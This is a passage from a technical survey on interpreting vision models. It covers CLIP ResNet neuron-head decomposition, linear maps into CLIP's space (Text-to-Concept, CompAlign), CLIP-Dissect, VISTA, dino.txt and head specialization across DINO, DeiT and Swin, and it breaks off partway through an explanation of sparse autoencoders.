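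When they do split a head's contribution by token, they use the tokens the head reads, which may not correspond to single image patches. After Swin merges patches, for example, one token covers several of the original patches.

### CLIP's ResNet models

The convolutional versions of CLIP have a text encoder, but the decomposition can't be carried far back through their layers. Each ResNet block adds its output to a running sum and then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If one block contributes 3 and the next −5, the ReLU returns 0, whereas applying it to each part separately would give 3 + 0 = 3. The rules above therefore can't divide the result between the two blocks.

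In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman therefore decomposed only what follows the last ReLU. The final convolutional block outputs a grid of $K$ positions with $C$ numbers at each, one per neuron. An attention-pooling layer then takes the place of the class token that a ViT carries through all its blocks. It averages the $K$ positions to make a class token, adds position information to all $K+1$ tokens, and lets the class token read from them through $H$ heads. Only the class token's result leaves the layer. The output is then a sum over pairs of one neuron and one head:

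$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = \sum_{n=1}^{C}\sum_{h=1}^{H} r^{n,h}(I), \qquad r^{n,h}(I) = \Big(\sum_{i=0}^{K} a_i^h(I)\, z_{i,n}(I)\Big)\, W_{VO}^{n,h}.$$

Here $z_{i,n}$ is the value of neuron $n$ at token $i$, $a_i^h$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to that token, and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is the neuron's row in the head's weight matrix. The bracket is a single number that depends on the image and scales this fixed row, so each neuron-head pair always contributes along one direction in the shared image-text space.

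Bu and Gandelsman confirmed this in OpenAI's RN50x16 model, where ImageNet accuracy was 70.7% after they replaced each neuron-head pair's contribution with its single direction. A whole neuron needs more directions because it acts through all the heads at once, in proportions that change from image to image. Accuracy was 66.9% with one direction per neuron and 70.0% with four. In CLIP's ViT models, by contrast, one direction per neuron had been almost enough.

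Few of the pairs matter much, since mean-ablating the weakest 80% lowered accuracy by only about 5%. To label a pair, Bu and Gandelsman wrote its direction as a weighted sum of word vectors, chosen from 30,000 common English words. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies, and its pair with head 21 responds most to clothing with butterflies on it. They saw the link to clothing in the images. The pair's strongest words were "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies", none of which refers to clothing. Some pairs still responded to unrelated things, and the method does not separate the contributions of anything before the last block.

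### A linear map into CLIP's space

For a model without a text encoder, the simplest approach is to translate its output into CLIP's. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, passed ImageNet's training images through both a given model $f$ and CLIP's ViT-B/16. They then looked for the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ that best predict CLIP's image vector from the model's:

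$$\min_{W,b}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} \big\lVert W^{\top} f(x) + b - M_{\text{image}}(x)\big\rVert_2^2.$$

This is ordinary linear regression and needs no labels or captions. Researchers can then compare the mapped image vectors with any sentence that CLIP's text encoder can process. Moayeri and colleagues allowed only linear maps because a more flexible map might change the meaning of the vectors it translates. For example, a deep network trained to imitate CLIP could learn to recognize things that the original model does not represent in any usable form.

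The maps worked well between very different models, often explaining more than 60% of the variance in the target vectors. Roughly a fifth of ImageNet's training images was enough to fit one. Moayeri and colleagues then classified images by comparing the mapped vectors with class names, as CLIP does. Self-supervised ViTs, trained without class labels, reached 85% accuracy on a task with 17 broad classes.

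Most of the models also recognized colors better than CLIP did, although the evidence is thin. The color test had only 11 images, each a patch of a single color, and when the researchers used a mapped ResNet-50 to predict 28 attributes of real photographs, color attributes were the least reliable. On handwritten digits and house numbers, most models did little better than chance, so the map did not give them CLIP's knowledge of digits. Moayeri and colleagues suggested that telling digits apart is of little use in ImageNet training.

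The way the map is trained affects which concepts it can identify. Moayeri and colleagues also trained a version to sort labeled ImageNet images by class name. Accuracy rose by about 5 points on tasks resembling ImageNet but fell by about 11 points on unrelated ones, such as textures and hair color. A map trained on class names can apparently discard information that isn't needed to tell the classes apart. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the original version to explain a classifier's decisions, with candidate descriptions from a language model and an image-text model.

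### CompAlign: a map for each component

Text-to-Concept translates only the final output. Since its map is linear, one could also apply it to each component's contribution, and the translated contributions would still add up to the translated output (apart from the constant $b$). But the regression is fitted only to the total, so it may translate a single head poorly if that head's output has little influence on the total or other heads partly cancel it.

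CompAlign gives each component $i$ its own linear map $f_i$ and trains all the maps together. Balasubramanian and colleagues first asked what such maps should preserve. Suppose a head's output varies strongly along a direction for shape, with variance 9, and weakly along one for texture, with variance 1. A map that stretches the texture direction fourfold raises its variance to 16. TextSpan, the algorithm that picks the descriptions along which a head's output varies most, would then label the head by texture. To rule this out, they set two conditions:

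- Within a component, if $\lVert u\rVert \le \lVert v\rVert$, then $\lVert f_i(u)\rVert \le \lVert f_i(v)\rVert$.
- Between components, if $\lVert u\rVert \le \lVert v\rVert$, then $\lVert f_i(u)\rVert \le \lVert f_j(v)\rVert$.

Their Theorem 1 states that linear maps which meet both conditions must satisfy $f_i^{\top} f_i = kI$, with the same constant $k$ for every component. In other words, each map can rotate or reflect vectors, and all maps must scale them by the same factor. The proof is short. If two vectors are equally long, each is at most as long as the other, so the first condition forces their images to be equally long too. A linear map that does this must stretch every vector by one factor. Applying the second condition to the same vector under two different maps shows that their factors are equal. Finally, a linear map that scales all lengths equally also preserves angles, which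 gives the equation. (The published proof has a plus sign where the formula for the inner product needs a minus, but this does not affect the result.)

The training loss combines this requirement with the aim of matching CLIP:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i \big\lVert f_i^{\top} f_i - I\big\rVert_F,$$

where $c_i$ is the contribution of component $i$ and $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's vector for the same image. The first term falls as the translated output points more nearly the same way as CLIP's. The second penalizes maps that are not orthogonal, meaning that they do more than rotate or reflect. It sets $k$ to 1, which costs nothing because the cosine ignores overall scale. Balasubramanian and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1/768 and trained for at most one pass through ImageNet's validation images, without labels.

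The theorem assumes that the length of a vector measures its importance, but a model may rely heavily on a direction along which its output varies little. The equation also can't hold exactly if CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than the model's. A map from DeiT's 768 dimensions to the 512 of CLIP's ViT-B/16, for instance, must send at least 256 independent directions to zero. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a feature receives the right name. A rotation preserves every length, but it could map the model's direction for stripes to CLIP's direction for beaches. Only the first term of the loss penalizes such errors, and it is computed on the sum of all components, so errors in different maps can cancel out.

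### The test on DeiT

DeiT's classifier has a vector for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so Balasubramanian and colleagues could label DeiT's components without CLIP. They ran TextSpan with these vectors as candidates and kept the ten classes it selected for each component. They then translated the components into CLIP's space, ran TextSpan with CLIP's vectors for the 1,000 class names, and counted how many of each component's ten classes were selected both times.

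| Method | Share of labels that match | Average cosine distance to CLIP's image vector |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| One map per component, without the orthogonality term | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| CompAlign | 0.185 | 0.17 |

Ten classes chosen at random would match 1% of the time on average, so all three methods recover some information. Most of the improvement comes from the separate maps. The orthogonality term adds another three percentage points, measured on a single model and without error bars. Even with CompAlign, fewer than 20% of the labels match.

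Exact matching is a strict test because it gives no credit for near misses. For one component, the classifier's labels were all indoor things, including a wardrobe, a desk, a library and a bathtub. CompAlign's list shared the bathtub, the dining table and the shoji screen, and its near misses included a filing cabinet and a bookstore. But it also included a snorkel, a red wolf and a Norwich terrier, which are plainly wrong if the classifier's labels are right. A CompAlign label is a useful hint about a component, but researchers should test it before they rely on it.

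### CLIP-Dissect: comparing responses to the same images

A translation into CLIP's space isn't always necessary. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, labeled single neurons by comparing which images activate them with which images CLIP matches to a word. The method has three steps and trains nothing:

1. Choose a set of images and a set of words, and use CLIP to compute how well each word matches each image. The scores form a table with a row for every image and a column for every word.
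2. Run the same images through the model under study and record how strongly the neuron responds to each. If it responds at many positions in an image, take the average.
3. Give the neuron the word whose column is most similar to the neuron's responses.

The result depends heavily on the measure of similarity. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, where each neuron stands for a known class. With the 1,000 class names as candidates and ImageNet's validation images, cosine similarity found the right name for only 15.9% of neurons, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate them. Their own measure, SoftWPMI, found it for 95.0%. For neuron $k$ and word $t$ it is

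$$\sum_{x} \log\big(1 + p(x\in B_k)\,(p(t\mid x)-1)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log p(t).$$

Here $p(t\mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word $t$ for image $x$, and $p(x\in B_k)$ is the probability that the neuron detects that image. The second probability falls from 0.998 for the image with the strongest response to 0.97 for the hundredth and is zero for all others, so the sum covers only 100 images. The last term lowers the score of words that would fit most neurons in the layer.

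Neurons in the last layer are an easy case, since each has a class name that was among the candidates. Oikarinen and Weng judged the descriptions to be a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. Some neurons have no simple description, and others respond to different things at different strengths, which a single word can't express.

In another test, CLIP-Dissect labeled the ResNet's last layer using CIFAR-100, which contains no images of dogs or birds. It still named 46 of the 118 dog-breed neurons and 22 of the 59 bird neurons correctly. It identified a heron neuron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, because the pictures that activated the neuron most were roughly the ones CLIP scored as most similar to "heron". The method can therefore name a concept correctly without any images of it, so a confident label doesn't prove that the images contained the concept.

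CLIP-Dissect works with any architecture because it needs only one number per image from each component. But an attention head outputs a vector for each image, and Balasubramanian and colleagues noted that the method does not extend easily to such components.

### Borrowing the labels of a language model

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, took their feature names from a language model. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For some language models, other researchers had trained SAEs and published a description of each feature. Labeling the features of an SAE trained on images is harder because a feature that responds to pictures of dogs may represent dogs, one breed or an action.

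Their method, VISTA, connects a frozen image model to a frozen language model with a single trainable linear map, the projector. The projector turns each patch's vector into a visual token that the language model reads alongside the words of a question. Ordinary training adjusts the projector until the language model describes images and answers questions about them correctly. VISTA adds a second loss, the error that the language model's SAE makes when it reconstructs the visual tokens:

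$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\big\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(e_v^l)-e_v^l\big\rVert_2^2.$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the error on the text, $e_v^l$ is a visual token in layer $l$ of the language model, and $M$ is the set of layers where the loss applies, usually the first five. The second loss pushes visual tokens towards combinations of features that the SAE learned from text, so researchers can look up those features' existing descriptions.

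To test the names, Kravets and colleagues took the three most active features in each layer and asked another AI model whether at least one description fitted something visible in the image. With DINOv2 and the language model Gemma-2-2B, the added SAE loss roughly tripled the share of matches, to 0.63. They also changed what the language model reported by adding a feature's direction to the patches that showed an object. In 59 of 100 images, the model then described the new object in place of the old one without inventing other details, compared with only 3 when they trained the projector without the SAE loss. The names therefore predict what the features do inside the language model.

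Kravets and colleagues also counted how many different visual tokens had the highest activation in at least one layer, and took this as a sign of how many concepts each image model activates per image. With Gemma-2-2B, the count averaged about 5 for CLIP, 8 for I-JEPA and 9 for DINOv2. One token can activate several features, though, and several tokens can activate the same one. The count therefore shows that the strongest activations are spread over more of the image in I-JEPA and DINOv2 than in CLIP, but it doesn't show that these models represent more concepts.

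The choice of language model can also change the results. In a related test, Kravets and colleagues measured how often the most active token for an object lay inside the object's bounding box. With the same image model, CLIP's score was 0.201 using Gemma-2-2B and 0.642 using the larger Gemma-2-9B. DINOv2 scored above 0.91 with all three language models they tried. They did not report the counts for the other two language models, so it is unclear how far the low figure for CLIP depends on Gemma-2-2B.

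### Do names from CLIP show only what CLIP sees?

Text-to-Concept, CompAlign and CLIP-Dissect all use CLIP to name features. One objection is that they can find only concepts that CLIP represents. If DINOv2 had a feature for the precise angle of a surface and CLIP did not represent surface angles, no candidate sentence would fit the feature, however many were tried.

Text-to-Concept would lose such a feature when mapping to CLIP's space, because its regression gives no weight to a direction that does not help to predict CLIP's vectors. CompAlign's orthogonality term discourages this, so the direction would survive, but the rest of the loss would barely constrain where in CLIP's space it ended up. TextSpan could then still return a description, which would be wrong. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that CLIP-Dissect works well only on concepts and images that CLIP handles well. They doubt that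 it would work without changes on a network that classifies astronomical images, for example.

Balasubramanian and colleagues replied with an experiment whose final comparison doesn't use CLIP. They first scored how much each component contributes to a property. For "pattern", they encoded phrases such as "spotted pattern" and "striped pattern" with CLIP. They then kept only the part of each translated contribution that lies in the space spanned by these encodings. A component's score is the correlation, across images, between this part of its contribution and the same part of the whole translated output. Finally, they picked the components whose score for one property most exceeded their scores for all other properties.

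They ran the search itself on the original contributions, before translation into CLIP's space. They added up the chosen components' vectors for a reference image and looked for other images with a similar sum. For a handbag with a leopard print, searching with the "pattern" components returned leopards, and searching with the "fabric" components returned other bags of similar glossy material. They concluded that some components specialize in certain properties and that the translation does not create this specialization.

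The examples support that conclusion, since the search doesn't use the translation, which therefore can't be what makes two handbags look alike. But the evidence is a set of selected examples, with no control group of random components. The researchers also adjusted the number of components separately for each reference image, until the results were related to it but not similar in every way. More importantly, they still used CLIP to choose the components. The experiment shows that some features with CLIP names exist in the other model's own space, but the objection concerns features without such names. Selecting the components with images that people had labeled for pattern or fabric would have removed CLIP from the experiment.

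The check on the scores has a similar weakness, because it relies on CLIP. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their ranking of components with a second ranking, based on how well each component finds the images that CLIP matches to a phrase. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.85 in five models.

The objection is therefore right that a list of CLIP names for another model's features may be incomplete, and the list doesn't show what is missing. It is weaker as an argument that the names merely reflect CLIP, because the models in Moayeri and colleagues' tests remained poor at recognizing digits after translation, and DeiT's labels agreed with its own classifier far more often than chance would predict.

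### Text encoders made for DINOv2 and DINOv3

Another way to avoid the objection is to train a new text encoder for the image model. Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) did this for DINOv2 with dino.txt, which they describe in *DINOv2 Meets Text*. They started from locked-image tuning (LiT), which uses CLIP's loss but trains only the text encoder. The table shows their results for several frozen models and, for comparison, a CLIP model they trained themselves. Retrieval is the share of captions whose nearest image was the right one.

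| Image model | Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy | Retrieval on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, ViT-L/14, frozen | 52.3% | 13.6% |
| I-JEPA, ViT-H/14, frozen | 67.7% | 20.1% |
| DINO, ViT-B/8, frozen | 71.3% | 26.5% |
| DINOv2, ViT-L/14, frozen | 78.8% | 30.2% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14, trained with its text encoder | 73.0% | 38.0% |

In this basic version, sentences and DINOv2's unchanged class token share one space, so researchers could apply TextSpan to DINOv2's heads as they do to CLIP's, without a translation that might distort the result. Jose and colleagues built the system to classify and segment images, but did not use it to label components.

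Their final version is less suitable for this purpose because it matches captions to the output of two trainable transformer blocks added on top of DINOv2. A name found this way may therefore describe something the blocks added. They added the blocks, and matched captions with the class token and the average patch token together, to improve retrieval. In their step-by-step comparison, the blocks raised retrieval from 35.1% to 42.1% and left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged. Further improvements brought ImageNet accuracy to 81.4%. *Streamlined Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Detection* (2026), which uses the DINOv3 version, notes that the blocks make patch tokens richer in meaning but slightly reduce local detail.

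Freezing the image model may also affect the quality of the names. Jose and colleagues found that their text encoder scored 4.2% lower than CLIP's on average on text-only tasks. A version trained without the two blocks, which is the best suited to describing DINOv2 itself, scored another 3.2% lower.

Siméoni and colleagues used the same recipe, including the two added blocks, for DINOv3. Later projects vary where the words come from:

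- *Synthetic Captions for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Segmentation* (2025) trains only a new text encoder for a frozen DINOv2, on captions written by the image-text model LLaVA-NeXT. Since LLaVA-NeXT sees images through CLIP, CLIP's view may return through the captions.
- *TDDN* (2026) connects a frozen DINOv3 to RoBERTa, a language model trained on text alone, by adding two trainable attention blocks to each. This avoids CLIP but again changes what the sentences describe.
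- *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) needs no captions. It trains a small network to map a classifier's features into the space of an ordinary text encoder, so that comparing them with the class names reproduces the classifier's original output. This suits models such as DeiT and Swin, but not DINOv2 on its own, which has no classifier.

Many projects on DINO models still use CLIP's vocabulary. *Talking to DINO* (2024) maps CLIP's sentence vectors into the space of DINOv2's patch tokens, and *DINOde* (2026) describes aligning DINO's patch features with CLIP's space as a common approach to segmenting images by text. A text encoder trained from scratch on web captions avoids CLIP's particular gaps, but it can learn only what is in the captions.

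## Do other models divide work among their components as CLIP does?

In CLIP, most of the direct effect on the output comes from attention heads in the last few layers, and some of these heads specialize in one recognizable property. Other vision transformers have specialized heads too, but models trained only on ImageNet seem to spread the same information over more layers and components. Much of the evidence comes from Balasubramanian and colleagues, who used RepDecompose to split the outputs of six models into parts and CompAlign to map those parts into CLIP's space.

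### Removing layers from the end

They mean-ablated each model's layers one after another, starting with the last, and measured ImageNet accuracy after each step.

| Model | Training images | Class labels in training | Accuracy as layers are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | yes | falls gradually |
| Swin, Base | ImageNet | yes | falls gradually |
| MaxViT, Small | ImageNet | yes | barely changes over the last four layers, then falls |
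| DINO, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | no | falls gradually |
| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | 142 million selected web images | no | soon reaches zero |
| CLIP (OpenCLIP), ViT-B/16 | part of LAION-2B | no | soon reaches zero |

The four ImageNet models reached zero only after more than half their layers had been removed. In all six models, the first few layers contributed little directly.

For a plain ViT, the test has a simple interpretation. If the direct effects of all blocks after block $m$ are replaced by their averages, what remains before the final normalisation is

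$$[Z^m]_{cls} + \text{constant}.$$

This is the running sum after block $m$, plus the average of everything removed. The test shows how early the running sum takes a form that the final classifier can use. Joseph examined this in single images by applying an ImageNet ViT's classifier to its intermediate states. For a photo of a cat sitting in a toilet, the classifier predicted a dog from the state before block 9 and a cat only from the state before block 10, so in this example the prediction was an animal before it was the correct animal.

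A sudden fall in accuracy could mean that the earlier layers lack the information, or that they represent it along directions the final classifier doesn't use. Training a new classifier at each depth would distinguish the two cases, but the procedure doesn't include this step.

### Data, objective or classifier?

Balasubramanian and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-trained models encode useful features redundantly across layers. Class labels can't fully explain this, because DINO was trained without them and still declined gradually. DINO and DINOv2 share a basic objective but were trained on different data, so the data is a plausible cause. But DINOv2 was also trained to match hidden patches, and its images were partly selected for their similarity to ImageNet. Only two models collapsed, so many other differences could be responsible.

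The classifier is another possible cause. DeiT, Swin and MaxViT learned their classifiers along with the rest of the network, on the task used in the test. CLIP can classify by comparing images with class names, while DINO and DINOv2 need a classifier trained separately. Balasubramanian and colleagues do not say how they obtained these classifiers. If DINO and DINOv2 had the same kind of classifier, it alone would not explain why they behaved differently. A better-controlled experiment would train a model with DINOv2's recipe on ImageNet alone and fit the same kind of classifier to every model.

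Despite its collapse, DINOv2 can classify ImageNet images without most of its heads if its other parts are retrained. In *Pruning as a Lens*, Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues (2026) selected a small number of heads from anywhere in the network, removed the others and retrained everything except the attention heads. The retrained DINOv2 reached 82.1% accuracy on ImageNet with 48 of ViT-B's 144 heads, 80.6% with 24 and 75.4% with only 6. A random choice of 24 heads gave 72.7%, so it matters which heads remain. Retraining may have taught the MLP layers to compensate for some of the missing heads, so the result does not show that the original heads duplicated one another.

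### Scoring components instead of labeling them

Gandelsman and colleagues gave some of CLIP's heads a single label, such as "colors" or "locations". Balasubramanian and colleagues dropped fixed labels because a component can encode several properties and a property can depend on several components. In Swin and MaxViT, they found that no single component responded strongly to any property, although groups of components encoded properties well. This may be partly because they split Swin and MaxViT into more than twice as many components as DeiT, so each component is a smaller part of the model. They also did not divide MaxViT's convolutional blocks, so they would have missed any specialization inside them.

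They instead gave every pair of component and property the correlation score that they also used for the leopard-print search. If $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are perpendicular directions that span the CLIP vectors of the $k$ phrases for property $p$, the score of component $i$ is

$$s_{i,p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{corr}_I\Big(\big\langle f_i(c_i(I)),\, b_j\big\rangle,\; \big\langle \textstyle\sum_m f_m(c_m(I)),\, b_j\big\rangle\Big),$$

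with $c_i$ and $f_i$ as in CompAlign and the correlation taken over all images $I$. A high score means that the component's contribution along these directions rises and falls with the whole output.

Correlation ignores size, so a component with a high score may have little effect. Suppose the whole output along a "striped" direction is 4, 0, 4 and 0 on four images. Component A contributes 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0, and component B contributes 3, 1, 2 and 0. A's correlation with the whole output is 1 and B's is 0.89, but B supplies half of the average difference between striped and plain images, while A supplies a twentieth.

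The scores also depend on the phrases, which Balasubramanian and colleagues chose arbitrarily. The phrases for "location" are sea, beach, forest, desert, city, sky and marsh. Those for "animal" name seven mammals, so a component that responds only to birds or fish could get a low score for animals.

The table shows how well the scores agreed with the CLIP-based reference ranking for each model, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Balasubramanian and colleagues ranked the components for each property and the properties for each component.

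| Model | Ranking components for a property | Ranking properties for a component |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 0.684 | 0.531 |
| DINO | 0.723 | 0.714 |
| DINOv2 | 0.703 | 0.716 |
| Swin | 0.801 | 0.628 |
| MaxViT | 0.849 | 0.681 |

In four of the five models, the score was better at finding the components relevant to a property than at finding what a given component does, which supports the decision to give up fixed labels. Agreement on components was high for locations, at 0.82 to 0.91, and lowest for shapes in DINOv2, at 0.51.

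Searching for forests and beaches with DeiT's components gave a similar result. The components with the highest location scores returned relevant images. Relevance declined with the score, but a large fraction of the components could still find the right scenes, so DeiT seems to have many components that represent location. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also treats specialization as a matter of degree, measuring how strongly a head distinguishes foreground from background, whichever of the two it favors.

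As in CLIP, the contributions in these models retain information about position. Balasubramanian and colleagues made heatmaps for ImageNet class names and used them to separate objects from backgrounds. They classified 77% of pixels correctly with DeiT, 76% with DINO, 72% with MaxViT and 71% with Swin. GradCAM, an older heatmap method, did worse on all four models, getting 47% to 70% right.

### Waterbirds in six models

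Balasubramanian and colleagues next used the scores to repeat the Waterbirds experiment, in which a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds on misleading backgrounds. For each model, they mean-ablated the ten components most associated with location but not with birds. They also rebuilt the dataset to exclude background photos that already contained birds. The last column below is calculated from their results.

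| Model | Worst-group accuracy | Average over the four groups | Share of worst-group errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7% → 74.4% | 72.7% → 79.0% | 48% |
| DINO | 80.0% → 91.1% | 90.0% → 93.8% | 56% |
| DeiT | 73.3% → 81.5% | 87.4% → 91.3% | 31% |
| Swin | 83.4% → 87.1% | 92.7% → 94.4% | 22% |
| MaxViT | 77.7% → 81.4% | 87.5% → 88.7% | 17% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% → 97.8% | 98.3% → 98.6% | 33% |

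Worst-group accuracy rose in all six models, so the method can find components that carry background information in models other than CLIP. CLIP gained the most percentage points, but it had the most room to improve. DINO's errors fell by a larger share than CLIP's, and DINOv2's fell by about the same share as DeiT's, even though DINOv2 gained only about one point. The gains in Swin and MaxViT may be small because the same number of components was removed from each model, and these two have more components.

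The models' starting scores may not be comparable, because Balasubramanian and colleagues do not explain how they got each model to classify waterbirds and landbirds. CLIP's 50.7% is close to the 47.7% that Gandelsman and colleagues measured for a larger CLIP model that classified by text, so CLIP probably used text here as well. DINO and DINOv2 can't classify by text, and if classifiers were trained for them on bird images, their scores also reflect that training. *You only need a good embeddings extractor to fix spurious correlations* (2022) reports that simple linear classifiers trained on the features of frozen models achieved state-of-the-art worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. DINOv2's high starting score is therefore weak evidence that it relies less on backgrounds than CLIP does.

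The ablation also lowered CLIP's accuracy from 92.0% to 81.4% for waterbirds on water and from 94.8% to 85.7% for landbirds on land. DINO's accuracy fell by 4.1 and 2.6 points on these groups, and Swin's did not fall. Some loss is expected because the background helps identify the bird in these groups, but the ten components may also have carried information about the birds themselves. In the original CLIP study, removing heads chosen by hand from a larger model left accuracy on both groups almost unchanged.

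That study also found that removing random heads could raise worst-group accuracy by up to ten points. Balasubramanian and colleagues report no such control, so it is unclear how much of their smaller gains depends on choosing location components. Like the original study, they examined only direct effects, so a model may still use the background indirectly.

### Head roles found without text

Researchers can also study a head's role from where it attends, which requires neither CLIP nor a list of phrases. The corner and edge heads that Joseph found in an ordinary ImageNet ViT are in its first layer, along with a "modulus head" that attends to patches at regular intervals. She took these heads as a sign that specialization is a general property of vision transformers. But the comparison with CLIP is loose, because the CLIP heads labeled by color or location are in the last four layers, and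 their labels describe their output, not where they attend. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues also report using sparse autoencoders to find specialized features for curves and spatial positions.

Joseph also found a late head with a more specific effect. Changing what head 4 in layer 11 passed to the class token switched the model's prediction from tabby cat to Border collie. The result was preliminary, and she did not settle whether the head plays the same role in other images of cats and dogs.

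Książek and colleagues studied DINOv2 by treating each head's attention as a network of connections between patches. They computed a map that gives strongly connected patches similar colors, and described three kinds of head:

- Convolutional heads, mostly in early layers, produce smooth maps that follow position.
- Semantic heads separate objects from backgrounds or pick out shapes and parts.
- Router heads produce a nearly uniform map with a few isolated patches that stand out.

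They suggested that router heads collect information from across the image and pass it on. They tested this by training classifiers on the final vector of a single patch, and the evidence was mixed. In ViT-B, the patches that stood out gave 54.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 47.7% for ordinary patches from the same maps. In the smaller ViT-S, the patches that stood out gave 37.7%, compared with 41.2% for ordinary patches.

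*Objects as Addresses* (2026) compares models more directly by applying one test to eight models of the same size: DINO, DINOv2 with and without registers (extra tokens that belong to no patch), DINOv3, a masked autoencoder, CLIP, SigLIP and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. The test measures whether a head can tell apart individual objects of the same kind, such as two zebras. It compares pairs of patches on the same zebra with pairs on different zebras, at the same distance and in the same direction, so neither proximity nor category can distinguish the two kinds of pairs. The score is the probability that a same-object pair ranks above a different-object pair, where 0.5 is chance.

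Comparing the patches' full vectors gave only 0.55 to 0.63. Comparing the signals that determine where heads attend gave 0.62 to 0.81, using the best head, chosen on separate images. In every model, these signals distinguished individuals better than the content the heads passed on, which was better at distinguishing categories.

In most of the models, a few heads were much better at this than the rest. The strongest were in the last layers of DINOv2, DINOv3 and the masked autoencoder. In the label-trained model, no head stood out. This fits the finding that such models spread information widely, but a simpler explanation is that training a model only to name the class "zebra" doesn't require it to tell two zebras apart.

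Even in DINO models, not every late head follows objects. In an example from *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026), two of the 12 heads in DINOv3's final layer miss parts of a man, and two others include much of the background. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) found considerable overlap between DINOv2's heads. In a picture of donuts in front of a box, all the heads attended at least partly to the box. After training with an additional loss, several heads each focused on a donut, and a second loss produced heads that attended to the box while avoiding the donuts. These are single examples, but they suggest that the training objective can change how clearly heads divide the work, even when the architecture stays the same.

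## How do sparse autoencoders find features in any vision model?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Kravets and colleagues used to borrow labels from a language model, learn features from a vision model's activations alone, without a text encoder or a list of concepts. The other methods described so far either borrow their labels from CLIP or study units fixed by the architecture, such as attention heads, which often combine several properties. Researchers can train SAEs the same way on CLIP, DINOv2 and a label-trained ViT, so SAEs have become the usual tool for comparing such models. Someone still has to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

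### How an SAE rewrites an activation

Let $x$ be the activation vector of one token, a list of $d$ numbers. The SAE has $n$ features, with $n$ larger than $d$. In the notation of Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, it computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

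The first formula is the encoder. It gives each feature an activation, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second formula is the decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$ from the active features. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_1.$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all feature activations, multiplied by a chosen constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most activations to zero. Stevens and colleagues also rescaled every column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to length 1 after each training step. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by halving the activations and doubling the length of the columns.

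Suppose a layer's vectors have only two numbers, and a patch showing a striped towel on a beach has the vector $x = (4, -1)$. The SAE has four features, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is (1, 1), and every entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$ is −0.5. The encoder subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$ from $x$ to get (3, −2), takes the dot product of that with each feature's direction, and adds −0.5 to each result.

| Feature | Direction | Value before ReLU | Activation |
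|---|---|---|---|
| stripes | (1, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| water | (−1, 0) | −3.5 | 0 |
| fur | (0, 1) | −2.5 | 0 |
| sand | (0, −1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Two features are active. The decoder returns 2.5 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0, −1) + (1, 1) = (3.5, −0.5), which is close to $x$, with an error of (0.5, −0.5). Four features fit into two dimensions because stripes and water share an axis. Sharing an axis works as long as the two rarely appear in the same patch.

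### ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs

The penalty causes the error in this example. Without the −0.5, the activations would be 3 and 2 and the reconstruction would be exact. But with $\lambda = 1$, the loss would be 0 + 5 = 5, compared with 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 for the version in the table. Training therefore makes active features systematically too weak, a problem known as shrinkage.

TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations for each token. With $k = 2$ and no encoder bias, the example gives 3 for stripes and 2 for sand, without an error. According to *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), TopK's weakness is its rigid limit, which gives a patch of plain sky the same $k$ as a patch of a crowded market. BatchTopK instead keeps the $B \times k$ largest activations in a batch of $B$ tokens, so complicated patches can use more features than simple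 ones. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, change what the dictionary has to reconstruct. They order the features and require several opening stretches of the list to work on their own:

$$\sum_j \lVert x-\hat{x}_{1:l_j}\rVert_2^2,$$

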